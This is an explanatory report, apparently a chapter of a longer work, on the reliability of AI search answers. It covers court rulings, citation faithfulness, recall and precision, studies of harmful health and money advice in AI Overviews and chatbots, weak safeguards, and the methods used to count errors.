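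The main argument against strict liability is that it could make companies remove too much. A search company that faced a lawsuit for every disputed sentence might suppress accurate warnings about real scams. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), an analysis by a German law firm, favors the Berlin approach partly for this reason. It also suggests that the most consequential part of the Munich ruling may be the company's duty, after a complaint, to compare the challenged answer with its sources even if the violation isn't obvious. That comparison would easily have revealed the error in the publishers' case, because the warning cited first was about somebody else.

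However, deleting one bad answer would not be enough, because the system writes a new overview each time. The Munich court considered that there was still a danger of repetition even though the original wording was gone. The doctor in Aachen found similar accusations when he changed the search terms. A lasting repair has to stop the system from linking the two parties, whatever the user types.

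## Attaching citations to the answer

A sentence in an AI answer sometimes comes from the page linked beside it, but the software may have found the page only after the model wrote the sentence. The page may not contain the claim at all, as the Munich publishers discovered. Readers will naturally assume that the sentence came from the page, because the link looks like a footnote.

### Ways to attach a link

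The simplest method is to have the model cite as it writes. The product numbers the retrieved passages and prompts the model to cite them. The model writes a marker, such as [2], and software turns it into a link. Because the model predicts the marker like any other token, it can write the wrong number, or one that matches no passage.

Another method is to match each sentence to the most similar page after the model has finished its answer. Matching software often compares numerical representations of meaning, which work well for finding pages on the same subject but less well for distinguishing details. "Keep pets off the lawn for 24 hours" and "Keep pets off the lawn for 48 hours" would score as almost identical, so matching alone could cite the current label for the wrong figure.

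A separate checker, typically another language model, can catch this mistake. It reads the sentence and a candidate page and judges whether the page supports the sentence. If the page doesn't, the system can try another page, leave out the link or rewrite the sentence. But each check takes time and money, and the checker can be wrong.

Research has not settled whether a model should cite sources while writing or add or check citations afterwards. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods, mostly on one small open model. Human reviewers judged every claim properly backed in 78% of the answers with later citations and 69% of those cited during writing. They also found citations that were fabricated or came from outside the reference collection in 37% and 41% of answers, respectively, so neither method was reliable with that model.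 Giving the model retrieved documents helped more than changing when it cited. The best method may also depend on the model. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026), matching answers to sources afterwards made a Qwen model better at citing the exact passage but worse at choosing the right document, and had the opposite effect on a Gemma model.

### What is known of each product

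Google has explained the most about how it attaches links, but not enough to establish how its system works. Its guide for website owners doesn't explain how its models find extra supporting pages for an answer, but a Google patent, *Generative summaries for search results*, describes one method. The system takes a portion of the finished summary, finds a candidate page and checks whether the page verifies that portion. If so, it adds a link; otherwise, it can try more pages, up to a set limit, before moving on.

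The patent also allows the summary to include information from the model's training that the retrieved pages do not contain. The system could therefore write a sentence from its training data, then find a page that supports it and link to that page. According to Search Engine Land's *Google patent describes how the Search Generative Experience works*, Google applied for the patent in March 2023. That was more than a year before AI Overviews reached the general public, and a patent shows what a company might build, so it is only a clue to what Google runs today.

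Outside developers can also use Gemini with Google's search in their own apps. Google's documentation for them explains that the links arrive as separate data, which list the sources for each stretch of text and mark where it starts and ends. This format would suit a system that matches links to the answer after writing it, but it does not prove that the system works that way.

The best evidence on how ChatGPT attaches citations comes from outside OpenAI. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) sent questions about US home internet services to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity every day for 90 days. They then reran the questions with the searches visible and found that ChatGPT cited only pages its own search had retrieved. But 46% of its brand mentions had no supporting page, which suggests that the model was naming companies from its training data. The study used a small model,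 GPT-5.4 nano, through OpenAI's developer interface, so the figures may not hold for the ChatGPT app.

Evidence on how Perplexity attaches citations is more indirect. In *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that Perplexity's Sonar models sometimes produced a numbered citation with no source behind it, and that Gemini did so more often. A model that writes its own citation numbers could easily make this mistake, but software that matches pages to finished sentences should not. Audits of Copilot show which pages it cites but little about how it attaches them.

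### Correct citations and faithful ones

Researchers call a citation correct if the cited page supports the statement, and faithful if the model also used that page to produce it. A false statement can have a correct citation, as when an answer says 24 hours and cites the old weedkiller label that gives that figure.

Suppose a model gives the 48-hour figure from its training and then links to the current label without having used it. The citation is correct but unfaithful. A reader who opens the label will find the right number. But if the manufacturer changes the figure to 72, the model may keep writing 48 and linking to the label, because the label never determined the answer.

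Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, 2024) argue that citations added after the answer is written are unfaithful by design, because they do not reflect how the model arrived at its answer. This is a little too strong for a system that chooses its citations from pages the model has just read, because the cited page may well be the one the model used, though a reader can't tell from the link whether it was.

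Citing while writing does not guarantee faithfulness either. Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, which Cohere trained specifically to answer from documents. They took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of another document without any supporting facts, and asked the question again. When the model repeated the phrase, it cited the altered document 12% of the time if the document was random, 57% if it was relevant but had not been cited before, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

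The experiment shows that a few matching words are often enough to make this model cite a document. The paper's summary goes too far in saying that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, because that figure comes from documents the researchers had doctored to attract citations. Ordinary answers may contain far fewer unfaithful ones.

Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, found a similar shortcut inside the small open model Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the model the same question with a relevant document and with an irrelevant one, copied internal signals from one run into the other, and measured how this changed the model's likelihood of starting a citation. The decision to cite depended heavily on whether a name in the question, such as Uganda, also appeared in the document. The model's internal representation of the answer had less influence than they expected, so choosing an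 answer and deciding to cite seem to be partly separate processes. When they strengthened the components involved in citing, the model supplied more than 90% of the citations it had previously missed. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but only in one model answering simple questions. If larger models rely on the same shortcut, they could easily cite a page about a different person with the same name.

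A model can also cite a page that it has not opened. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, tested models on 225 facts that had changed since their training, such as footballers' clubs and companies' chief executives. GPT-5.6 Luna, using OpenAI's web search, answered from search snippets alone in 53.6% of the cases where it searched. For example, Enrique Lores became PayPal's chief executive on March 1, 2026. When the researchers asked the model that August whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive, it ran one search, opened none of the 18 results and answered yes, with a link to an outdated article on PayPal's website.

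Most answers in this study were right, and Luna answered 93.5% of plain questions correctly. Across seven setups with a fixed set of search results, citations to pages that contradicted the answer were uncommon, occurring in 6.4% of answers when the model had opened no page and 2.3% when it cited a page it had opened. (Walters and colleagues call these citations "unfaithful", but they measured a failure of support.) Part of the gap may arise because models open fewer pages on some kinds of question than on others. But supplying the page directly did help a Gemma model tested on 50 sports claims. It endorsed 14 outdated claims when it had to find the page itself and none when the researchers supplied it.

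When a question requested a source, a reader who opened the cited link would usually have caught an out-of-date answer. Of the 33 citations given with out-of-date answers, 27 led to a page that contradicted the answer, compared with 6 of 694 for up-to-date answers.

### Citation recall and precision

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) introduced two measures that have become standard for judging citations. Citation recall is the share of statements fully supported by their citations. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to.

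recall = fully supported statements ÷ all statements about the world

precision = supporting citations ÷ all citations

If two pages together support a whole sentence but neither does so alone, both count as supporting it. The table applies these rules to a four-sentence answer about the imaginary weedkiller.

| Sentence | Linked pages | Fully supported? | Supporting citations |
|---|---|---|---|
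| Keep pets off the lawn for 48 hours. | The current label, which gives 48 hours, and a review that never mentions pets | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| It kills dandelions and clover. | A page that covers only dandelions and another that covers only clover | Yes, by both together | 2 of 2 |
| It is safe on every lawn grass. | The current label, which warns that it kills some grasses | No | 0 of 1 |
| Apply it on a dry day. | None | No | None |

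Two of the four sentences have full support, so recall is 2/4 = 50%. Three of the five citations support their sentence, so precision is 3/5 = 60%.

Recall and precision are both needed. A product that linked every sentence to hundreds of pages might have high recall but very low precision, while one that linked only its safest sentence could reach 100% precision and leave the rest of the answer unsupported. Neither score shows whether the answer is true. An answer copied entirely from the old label would score 100% on both, as would an answer written from memory with well-matched links.

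Liu and colleagues used the measures to test four early products in February and March 2023. They asked each one 1,450 questions, and 34 trained annotators judged the answers and rated their usefulness from 1 to 5.

| Product | Recall | Precision | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |
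| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% | 4.50 |

YouChat rarely cited anything, which sharply lowered the average recall. The other three averaged 65%. The figures are now mainly of historical interest, because the models and search systems behind such products have changed completely.

The study also found that answers people considered more useful tended to have less precise citations, with a correlation of −0.96. Correlating just the four product averages in the table gives the same figure, so it is weak evidence of a general rule. Liu and colleagues suggest that copying may explain it. Bing Chat stayed close to its sources, which made its citations precise even when the copied text didn't answer the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it repeated material about biological evolution. Annotators may have preferred products that answered the question,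 and fluent text gave them no reason to suspect the links.

### How citations fail

Citations can fail in ways that recall and precision do not detect.

| Failure | Weedkiller example | Effect on the measures |
|---|---|---|
| No link | The 48-hour figure has no source beside it. | Lowers recall |
| Dead or invented link | The address leads to an error page. | Lowers both |
| Page without the claim | The link leads to a review that never mentions pets. | Lowers precision, and recall if no other link supports the claim |
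| Wrong publisher credited | The answer credits a university with the manufacturer's advice. | None if graders check only the linked text |
| Copy in place of the original | The link leads to a shop's copy of the label. | None |

Even the first failure, a missing citation, is hard to count. In the home internet study, Chen and Koudas found no link in 30.8% of ChatGPT's answers, 15.6% of Gemini's and 95.8% of Perplexity's. Yet Zhang, He and Yao (2026), in *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption*, report an average of 16 citations per question for Perplexity, more than for ChatGPT or Google. Chen and Koudas counted links in the answers that Perplexity's developer interface returned, while Zhang and colleagues used a public collection of the sources each platform had selected. The difference probably comes more from where each team looked for citations than from a change in Perplexity.

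A link can also stop working. Gemini sends some of its links through redirect addresses that expire, so someone checking the answer later may not be able to reach the page. An invented address is worse because it never led to a page.

Citing pages that do not contain the claim is a particular concern in medicine. In a 2025 *Nature Communications* paper, researchers used SourceCheckup, an automated system for checking medical citations, and found that between 50% and 90% of responses from several language models were not fully supported by the sources they cited. This range is a share of whole responses, not of statements as Xu and colleagues describe it. That is a much harsher standard, because one unsupported statement makes the whole response fail. If each of an answer's ten statements independently has a 93% chance of being supported, the chance that all ten are supported is 0.93¹⁰, or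 about 48%, so roughly half of such answers would fail with only 7% of statements unsupported. For GPT-4o with web search, the SourceCheckup team found that about 30% of individual statements were unsupported. Xu and colleagues put the share of unsupported claims in AI Overviews at 11% in spring 2026, though on different questions and with a different method.

*AI search engines are confidently wrong more than half the time* (Nolan, 2025) describes the best-known test of how AI products credit publishers. In March 2025, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight products excerpts from news articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. The products answered more than 60% of the questions incorrectly. Perplexity had the lowest reported error rate, 37%, while Grok 3 was wrong on 94%. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles and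 signaled doubt only 15 times. Unlike the other products, Copilot declined more questions than it answered.

Some answers contained made-up links. Others cited syndicated or copied versions of an article instead of the original. A copy may contain the right words, but the original publisher loses the credit and the visit, and the copy may lack later corrections. A licensing deal between a publisher and an AI company did not guarantee an accurate citation.

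The 60% figure is weak evidence about ordinary search answers. Few people paste in an excerpt and ask who published it, and a product could fail this task while answering most everyday questions correctly. The result is still embarrassing, because a conventional search engine is well suited to finding an exact phrase. The test is better evidence that, in early 2025, these products would confidently name a source they hadn't found.

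### Pages visited but not cited

An accurate list of links can still omit pages that influenced the answer. Strauss and colleagues examined 13,929 answers that users of LMArena, a website for comparing models, received in March and April 2025. For each answer, they subtracted the number of pages cited from the number of relevant pages in the model's search log.

| Model family | Median pages in the log | Median pages cited |
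|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 2 | 2 |
| Google Gemini | 4 | 0 |
| Perplexity Sonar | 10 | 5 |

GPT-4o's perfect match is less impressive than it looks. About 7% of its citations were missing from its log, and Strauss and colleagues suspect that OpenAI removed most uncited pages from the log before sharing it. A company that shared a more honest log, with the uncited pages left in, would score worse on this measure.

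Gemini's result may also be a poor guide to Google's own products. Strauss and colleagues found no clickable citation in 92% of Gemini's answers, but they counted links in the text, and Google's developer interface supplies links as separate data. Some of the missing citations may therefore have been lost between Google and LMArena.

Strauss and colleagues call the failure to cite pages a form of exploitation, because publishers supply the material and receive neither credit nor visitors. But the study doesn't show that the model used every page in its log, and there is nothing wrong with an author reading ten articles and citing only the best five. The design of the search system still clearly affects how many sources are cited. On identical questions, models added between 0.19 and 0.45 citations for each additional page they visited, depending on the model.

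Citation counts are also a poor measure of how much each page contributed. Zhang and colleagues estimated this on a scale from 0 to 1, using signs such as shared wording and how often the answer cited the page. ChatGPT cited about 7 pages per question with an average influence of 0.27, while Google cited 12 and Perplexity 16, both with an average of about 0.06. These scores can't establish faithfulness, because a page can resemble an answer without having shaped it, but they suggest that many links in a long list contribute very little to the answer.

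### Whether readers check

Links protect readers from errors only if readers open them, and few do. Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of about 900 US adults in March 2025. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits to a results page with an AI summary, and on 15% of visits to a page without one. They clicked a link inside the summary on 1% of visits to pages with a summary.

Pew's comparison cannot prove that the summaries caused the drop, because searches that trigger a summary differ from those that don't. Agarwal and Sen addressed this problem with a randomized field experiment. According to Xu and colleagues, it found that AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38% and increased searches without any click by 33%. People did not report being more satisfied. Some of the lost clicks were surely unnecessary, since someone who wants a film's release date has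 little reason to open a page about it. But the experiment did not measure whether people skipped only unnecessary checks.

A reader who repeats a question later to check the answer may not get the same sources. In *Scoring With the Engine*, Tannenbaum (2026) repeated a small set of commercial questions on consecutive days and found that about two-thirds of the cited links had changed.

Citations can also make an answer more convincing to people who never open them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), Ding and colleagues showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. People trusted the answers more when they had citations, even if the researchers had chosen the citations at random. Those who checked the citations reported less trust. They may have found that the sources were irrelevant, or they may have checked because they already doubted the answer.

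## Harmful advice on health, emergencies and money

Few readers open the links beside an AI answer, so they may act on a mistake without checking it. Wrongly reading that Yo-Yo Ma never entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame might lead someone to answer a quiz question wrong, but the same kind of mistake about a blood test could keep them from seeing a doctor.

### What makes an error dangerous

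How dangerous a wrong answer is depends on what the reader uses it to decide, whether the reader can tell that it is wrong, and how soon harm follows. Almost any adult can see that the famous advice to eat rocks is absurd. An overview that told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods was much more dangerous because it sounded like ordinary advice on healthy eating. Many of these patients need such foods to keep their weight up, and those who lose too much weight may be unable to have treatment. The example comes from Patient Information Forum's *Google AI Search results & the Health Sector*, a report that British health charities compiled in May 2025 and published in January 2026.

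A wrong drug dose can injure someone within hours, before anyone can correct it. Slower harm leaves time for a correction, but its cause is harder to recognize. Liver disease often has no symptoms until its late stages, so a person who skips a follow-up appointment after reading that their result is normal may feel well for years and never connect the illness with a search. Menczer (2026) argues in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that harm from AI health advice leaves no record outside the platform, that users have no channel for reporting it, and that independent researchers cannot measure it. The lack of documented injuries is therefore weak evidence that injuries are rare.

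An answer can do harm through what it states or what it omits. A fact-checker can catch a harmful statement, such as "Take a double dose", by examining each claim. This method can miss a harmful omission, because every claim in the answer may be correct and supported. For example, an answer might give the normal range for a liver test without mentioning that some people with serious liver disease have normal results.

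Omitting two words can make an answer misleading. According to the charities' report, the mental health charity Mind found an overview that said a manic episode lasts a week, when an episode must last *at least* a week to count as mania. Someone in a second week of symptoms might conclude that they had something else, or that their symptoms would soon pass. To detect omissions reliably, a grader needs a list, written in advance, of what a good answer should contain.

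### AI Overviews against physicians' criteria

In September 2026, Agnoli and colleagues sent Google 3,611 health questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of realistic health conversations. Physicians wrote separate grading criteria for each conversation. An answer gains points for content the physicians wanted to see and loses points for content they wanted it to avoid. For example, one criterion gives 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and another deducts 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed dose.

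An answer's score is the points it gains minus the points it loses, divided by the most it could gain. Suppose the criteria for a question offer 20 points for good content and deduct 4 for one bad claim. An overview that gains 10 points but makes the bad claim scores (10 − 4)/20 = 30%.

The study collected 3,474 usable overviews, and GPT-4.1 graded them on a median of 12 criteria each. In a check on earlier model answers, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians slightly more closely than physicians agreed with one another. That check covered only the 34 general criteria that HealthBench applies to many conversations, while most of the criteria in the study were specific to a single conversation.

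| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| All criteria | 38.2% of available points |
| Accuracy | 54.2% of available points |
| Completeness | 21.6% of available points |
| Communication quality | 64.7% of available points |
| Passed a general check for factual errors | 93.4% of 861 overviews |
| Made a specific claim that physicians had flagged as inaccurate or potentially harmful | 22.2% of 2,065 overviews |
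| Referred the user to care with appropriate urgency | 94.9% of 413 overviews |

The overviews lost roughly 46 of every 100 accuracy points, 89% of them for missing content and 11%, or about 5 points, for stated errors. An overview that never mentions antibiotics, for example, loses the same 7 accuracy points as one that recommends them for a cold. The accuracy score therefore does not mean that almost half of the overviews' statements were false. The overviews scored far lower on completeness, which covers key steps, caveats and warning symptoms. They were slightly shorter than the chatbot answers for which HealthBench was designed, which may have lowered their scores, although longer overviews scored only a little higher.

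The 22.2% figure is more worrying because it concerns mistakes that physicians had foreseen. In one case, the claim to avoid was advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that could become toxic within days. The rate applies only to questions for which physicians had named a claim to avoid, but even if the other overviews contained nothing harmful, about 13% of the whole set would have made a flagged claim. Some of these claims were inaccurate rather than harmful, and the grader will have misjudged others. But a general impression of accuracy is a poor guide here, since 28% of the overviews that passed the general check for factual errors still made a flagged claim.

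The overviews did best on emergency questions, with the highest combined score for accuracy and completeness (62.0%) and the lowest rate of flagged claims (13.0%). They gave the wrong level of urgency on only about 21 of 413 questions, though any of those errors could have been serious. The highest rate of flagged claims, 35.4%, was on questions testing whether an answer gave the right amount of detail. Agnoli and colleagues classed both groups as high risk, so their average for high-risk questions is hard to interpret. When they removed the criteria about seeking care, the score for high-risk questions fell from 52.4% to 35.9%, because the overviews were much better at telling people to see a doctor than at giving other advice.

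HealthBench questions are longer than most searches, and 1,445 of them were conversations whose user messages the researchers joined into a single search. However, the combined score on single messages of 44 words or fewer was 39.6%, almost the same as the 39.3% for the full set. All the answers date from three days in September, before Google put the newer Gemini 4 models into search. The study shows that overviews fall well short of a good medical answer. It does not show that a reader would have learned more from the top five links, because the researchers did not grade the ordinary results against the physicians' criteria.

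### Why citations did not predict accuracy

Agnoli and colleagues also checked whether the cited pages supported the overviews. After correcting for the judge model's mistakes, they estimated that the pages supported 56.7% of the cited statements they could check. Factual claims with no citation made up 20.8% of all statements. One overview advised a parent to keep their child awake after a bump to the head, but none of the cited pages contained that instruction.

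Overviews with no citations were more common on high-risk questions (17.6%) than on low-risk ones (6.4%). Question length explains much of the difference. Among short, single-message questions, the rates were 7.5% and 4.3%.

How well the cited pages supported an overview had almost no relation to its combined score for accuracy and completeness (correlation 0.01). Overviews without citations scored 40.4%, and those with citations scored 39.2%. For short questions alone, the correlation was still only 0.06. Counting the links therefore gives a reader very little information about whether medical advice is sound.

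Agnoli and colleagues offer three explanations, and more than one could be true. The web pages may be out of date or differ from medical consensus, in which case copying them faithfully would not improve an answer. Gemini may rely more on its memory than on the retrieved pages. Or the system may add the links after writing the answer. The study's results can't establish which of these explanations are correct. A better test would be to ask Gemini the same questions with and without search and compare the answers.

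How the study measured quality may also have contributed. Answers lost most of their points for missing content, while the support check covered only the sentences present, so the two scores largely measured different things.

### Pregnancy and baby care

In an earlier study, *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) looked for danger signs but did not grade each answer against medical criteria. They ran 1,508 searches about pregnancy and baby care in April 2025, most of them real questions from a public collection of Bing searches. Google showed an overview for 84% of the searches. On 322 results pages it also showed a featured snippet, an extract from a single web page, which let the researchers compare two answers to the same question.

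About a third of the pairs were inconsistent. Flat contradictions, such as "safe" against "unsafe", made up only 1.8% of all pairs. Numbers differed in 18.7%, and 11.8% differed in some other important way, such as the severity of a risk or the age at which advice applied. The inconsistency rate was 40.7% for the highlighted text alone, which may be all a hurried parent reads. One contradiction concerned whether pregnant women can eat feta, which can carry listeria, a bacterium that can cause miscarriage.

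These figures are not error rates for AI Overviews, because the researchers did not determine which answer was right, and the snippet could have been the wrong one. Some differences in numbers may also reflect real variation, since babies do not all reach a milestone in the same week. But a parent who sees two confidently worded answers cannot easily tell whether one is wrong or the difference reflects normal variation.

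Hu and colleagues also found advice to consult a health professional in about 11% of overviews and 7% of snippets. Nobody has established which questions need such advice, so the other 89% of overviews weren't necessarily unsafe. A question about when babies usually smile, for example, probably doesn't need it. Explicit advice to see a professional was more common, at 13% to 21%, on a set of yes-or-no questions such as whether infants can have juice. Reassuringly, asking whether something was "safe" or "unsafe" on these questions made no statistically significant difference to whether the overview emphasized benefits or harms.

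### The Guardian's reports and Google's reply

In January 2026, the *Guardian* showed several misleading overviews to health charities and medical experts. Search Engine Journal's *The Guardian: Google AI Overviews Gave Misleading Health Advice* summarizes their findings. One example was the pancreatic cancer diet. Another overview listed the Pap test, which screens for cervical cancer, as a test for vaginal cancer. A clear result could falsely reassure a woman with symptoms.

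Google replied that many of the examples were incomplete screenshots, that the overviews linked to reputable sources and recommended seeking expert advice, and that the "vast majority" of overviews were factual and helpful. It also said, as it had in 2024, that overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets. Hu's team had found that overviews and snippets disagreed on about a third of the pages where both appeared, so matching the snippets is a modest standard for medical advice.

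When asked for the normal range for liver blood tests, Google's AI overview gave numbers that, according to the British Liver Trust, fitted only adult men. The overview drew on three American sources and one Indian one, and the charity warned that normal values in those countries could differ from British ones by a factor of up to 10. It also said that about 20% of people with results outside the range have a completely healthy liver. The overview could therefore falsely reassure some readers and needlessly frighten others.

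On January 11, the *Guardian* reported that Google had removed the overviews for two searches about liver tests. Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) confirmed two days later that they were gone. Google told Gizmodo that its clinicians had reviewed the examples and that "in many instances, the information was not inaccurate" and was supported by high-quality websites. Even if this was true of the listed numbers, it did not answer the charity's main objection, which was about what the list left out. Charities had criticized the overviews as unsafe as well as incomplete.

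These examples can't show how often overviews give bad advice, because the charities and the newspaper selected them. The charities also had a grievance, since half of the organizations at the meeting behind the May 2025 report had lost web traffic, and most of those blamed AI Overviews. But the charities know the diseases they work on well, and their explanations of why each answer was dangerous are specific enough for a doctor to check.

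### Money and legal rights

The best public tests of consumer advice come from Which?, a British consumer organization. In September 2025, it asked six products 40 questions about money, law, health, consumer rights and travel. Its experts marked the answers for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility, which included clear warnings. In 2026, it asked the free versions of five products 15 questions about personal finance and marked the answers on similar criteria.

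| Product | Overall, 2025 | Overall, money test 2026 | Accuracy, money test | Ethical responsibility, money test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 69% | 68% | 67% | 69% |
| Copilot | 68% | 66% | 66% | 60% |
| Google AI Overviews | 70% | 63% | 61% | 60% |
| ChatGPT | 64% | 60% | 58% | 54% |
| Perplexity | 71% | 60% | 58% | 47% |
| Meta AI | 55% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

Experts assigned these scores, so an accuracy score of 61% does not mean that 39% of the answers were wrong. The questions changed between the two tests, so the overall columns cannot show a trend. Perplexity went from first place to joint last, which suggests that the rankings depend heavily on what the testers ask. DIGIT reports that in the 2025 test Gemini did better than AI Overviews on money and consumer rights but worse on law and health. Gemini again did better than AI Overviews in the 2026 money test.

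In 2025, Which? asked AI tools how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance in an ISA, a British account that shelters savings and investments from tax. ChatGPT and Copilot did not notice that the allowance was only £20,000, and gave advice that could have led someone to break the tax rules. In 2026, Copilot and AI Overviews quoted capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024, and ChatGPT recommended a savings product that did not exist.

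Some answers were wrong for the reader's country. When asked about travel insurance for people with existing medical conditions, ChatGPT and Gemini described American policies, under which insurers look back 60 to 180 days. British insurers generally ask about conditions from at least the past two to five years. A British traveler who followed the American rule could leave out a heart problem and learn of the mistake only when the insurer refused a claim. The error is partly understandable because the question did not mention Britain, but people rarely tell a search engine which country they live in.

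The legal errors often left out a condition. British broadband customers can leave a contract without penalty if their connection is too slow, but only if their provider has signed a voluntary code. AI Overviews and Meta AI presented this right as applying to every contract. Gemini advised withholding money from a builder who does a bad job, but Which? warns that this could put the customer in breach of contract. Gemini also failed to suggest taking legal advice before going to court. There is little evidence on legal advice for the public, as law was only one of four subjects in the 2025 test. Professional legal tools also make many mistakes, but their users have the training to catch some of them.

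Google objected that 15 questions are too few to be representative. That is a good reason to distrust small differences between the scores, but an outdated tax rate is wrong whatever the sample size. OpenAI reported different results when it repeated the test with search switched on. Which? notes that web search is often off by default, so ChatGPT may have made some of its mistakes without searching. Ordinary users of the free version could still encounter those mistakes. The tools did better when the web had a clear answer, for example on how to pay off debt or how much the state pension is worth.

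### How the safeguards fail

Search companies can withhold a risky answer, add a warning or send the user to a professional, and Google does all three. Some of the best evidence on withholding comes from Hu and colleagues, who accidentally discovered 157 overviews in the code of the results page that were hidden from the user. About 16% of the hidden overviews had little relevance to the question, compared with 1% of visible ones, and only 31% were consistent with the featured snippet, compared with 67% of visible ones. The hidden overviews also often contained anti-vaccination or anti-abortion material. Google's filter was therefore catching some bad answers, at least in April 2025.

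Withholding AI answers for particular search phrases can fail because it misses other ways of asking the same question, as happened with liver tests. Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) reports the British Liver Trust's warning that "lft reference range" still produced the misleading summary after the removals. At the end of January, the British Liver Trust (2026) welcomed Google's changes but cautioned that a reworded question might still bring up a misleading answer.

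Agnoli and colleagues urge Google to disable overviews, or simply refer people to a doctor, when a question is too complex or risky. Their results support the second option, because overviews usually recognized an emergency. Blocking whole topics would stop the harmful advice, but it would also remove a prominent instruction to get help. A referral alone would keep that instruction and leave out the detailed advice.

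Warnings are easier to add but protect less. Google told Which? that it builds reminders to double-check into its products and recommends consulting professionals on medical, legal and financial matters. The marks for ethical responsibility, between 47% and 69% in the money test, suggest that such warnings were often missing or weak. A general warning also appears beside good and bad answers alike, so it does not help readers tell them apart. Someone who has just read that their liver result is normal has little reason to act on a line about consulting a doctor. OpenAI and Microsoft responded to the tests by pointing to links for checking answers, but hardly anyone follows those links.

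Referring people to care works only if the system detects that they need it. A person experiencing psychosis may search for "I'm being spied on", which does not look like a health question. Mind reported that overviews for such searches could encourage a delusion by focusing on how to identify the spy. In July 2026, Common Sense Media reported that Google's AI features had mishandled searches about mental health crises on children's accounts (Bonggolto, 2026, *Google Search AI is under fire after safety report slams its safeguards*). Google disputes the report. A referral can also lead to the wrong place. For "hearing voices", Google recommended a service that helps only young people, and the link went to a different children's helpline.

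When these safeguards fail, the only one left is for somebody to complain. The British Liver Trust identified the problem with liver tests in early 2025, but Google removed the overviews only in January 2026, after the *Guardian* had publicized it. The MS Society, a British charity for people with multiple sclerosis, found a quicker remedy when an overview wrongly presented two separate forms of the disease as successive stages. The overview became correct after the charity published a web page that answered the exact question, much the same technique that a reporter used to reach the top of a hot-dog ranking. But the MS Society had found this error only by chance, and a charity cannot search for every possible question about its disease.

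## How errors are detected and counted

Chance discoveries like the MS Society's cannot show how often a product fails. To estimate a rate, someone has to choose a set of questions, collect the answers and judge them all by the same rule. Each way of doing this misses some kinds of error entirely.

| Method | What it needs | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with known answers | A list of questions with checked answers | Wrong answers to the question asked | Errors in the rest of the text |
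| Expert reading | People who know the subject and have time | Missing context, misleading wording, outdated facts | Rare errors, because experts can read only so many answers |
| Claim checking | The text of the cited pages | Claims that the pages do not support | Falsehoods copied from a bad page, and omissions |
| Repeated asking | Many runs of one question | Guesses that change between runs | Errors that recur every time |
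| Comparison with another feature | Two answers on the same page | Contradictions | Errors that both answers share |
| Checks before display | A fast automatic detector | Errors that the product can still stop | Whatever the detector overlooks |
| User and press reports | Someone who notices | Failures that nobody thought to test for | Plausible errors, and the overall rate |

### Questions with known answers

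The simplest test is to ask questions whose answers the tester already knows. The best-known collection is SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. According to *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), one person wrote each question and answer and linked to a supporting page. A second person answered the question independently, and the team kept it only if the two answers matched. To keep the test difficult, the team also required at least one of four answers from OpenAI's models to be wrong.

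A judge model (a language model used as a grader) compares each new answer with the reference and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. This is easy for a judge model. Wei and colleagues checked 300 graded answers and disagreed with only two grades.

The grading is easy because every question must have a single, indisputable answer that never changes. But these rules exclude many of the situations in which AI search goes wrong. They leave out questions whose answers change, which could show whether a product relies on outdated pages, as Google seems to have done with Hulk Hogan's death. They also leave out ambiguous questions, such as one that asks for the capital of Georgia without specifying the country or the US state. And because the questions were chosen to be hard, the share that a product gets wrong is not its error rate on everyday searches.

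Oumi, the startup that tested AI Overviews for the *New York Times*, used SimpleQA questions as searches and GPT-5 to judge the answers. Webb notes that GPT-5 checked only the fact the question asked for (*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, 2026), so an overview that gave the right year and then added two false sentences would have counted as correct. Google objected that SimpleQA does not represent real searches and that its answer key contains errors.

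### Errors in the answer key

OpenAI had already estimated how many of the questions were faulty. Wei and colleagues gave 1,000 of them to a third person, and the judge model marked 56 of that person's answers wrong. On inspection, 15 of those answers were right, 13 were the person's own mistakes, such as misreading a source, and 28 (2.8% of the 1,000) exposed faults in the questions. Some questions were ambiguous, such as one that asked for the distance between two cities without specifying by road or by air. Others had more than one right answer. One asked what year an exhibition showed John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, which it did in both 2014 and 2015.

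The true figure could well be higher, because this check finds a fault only when the third person disagrees with the answer key. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the questions, so all three people could easily have read the same incorrect article and agreed.

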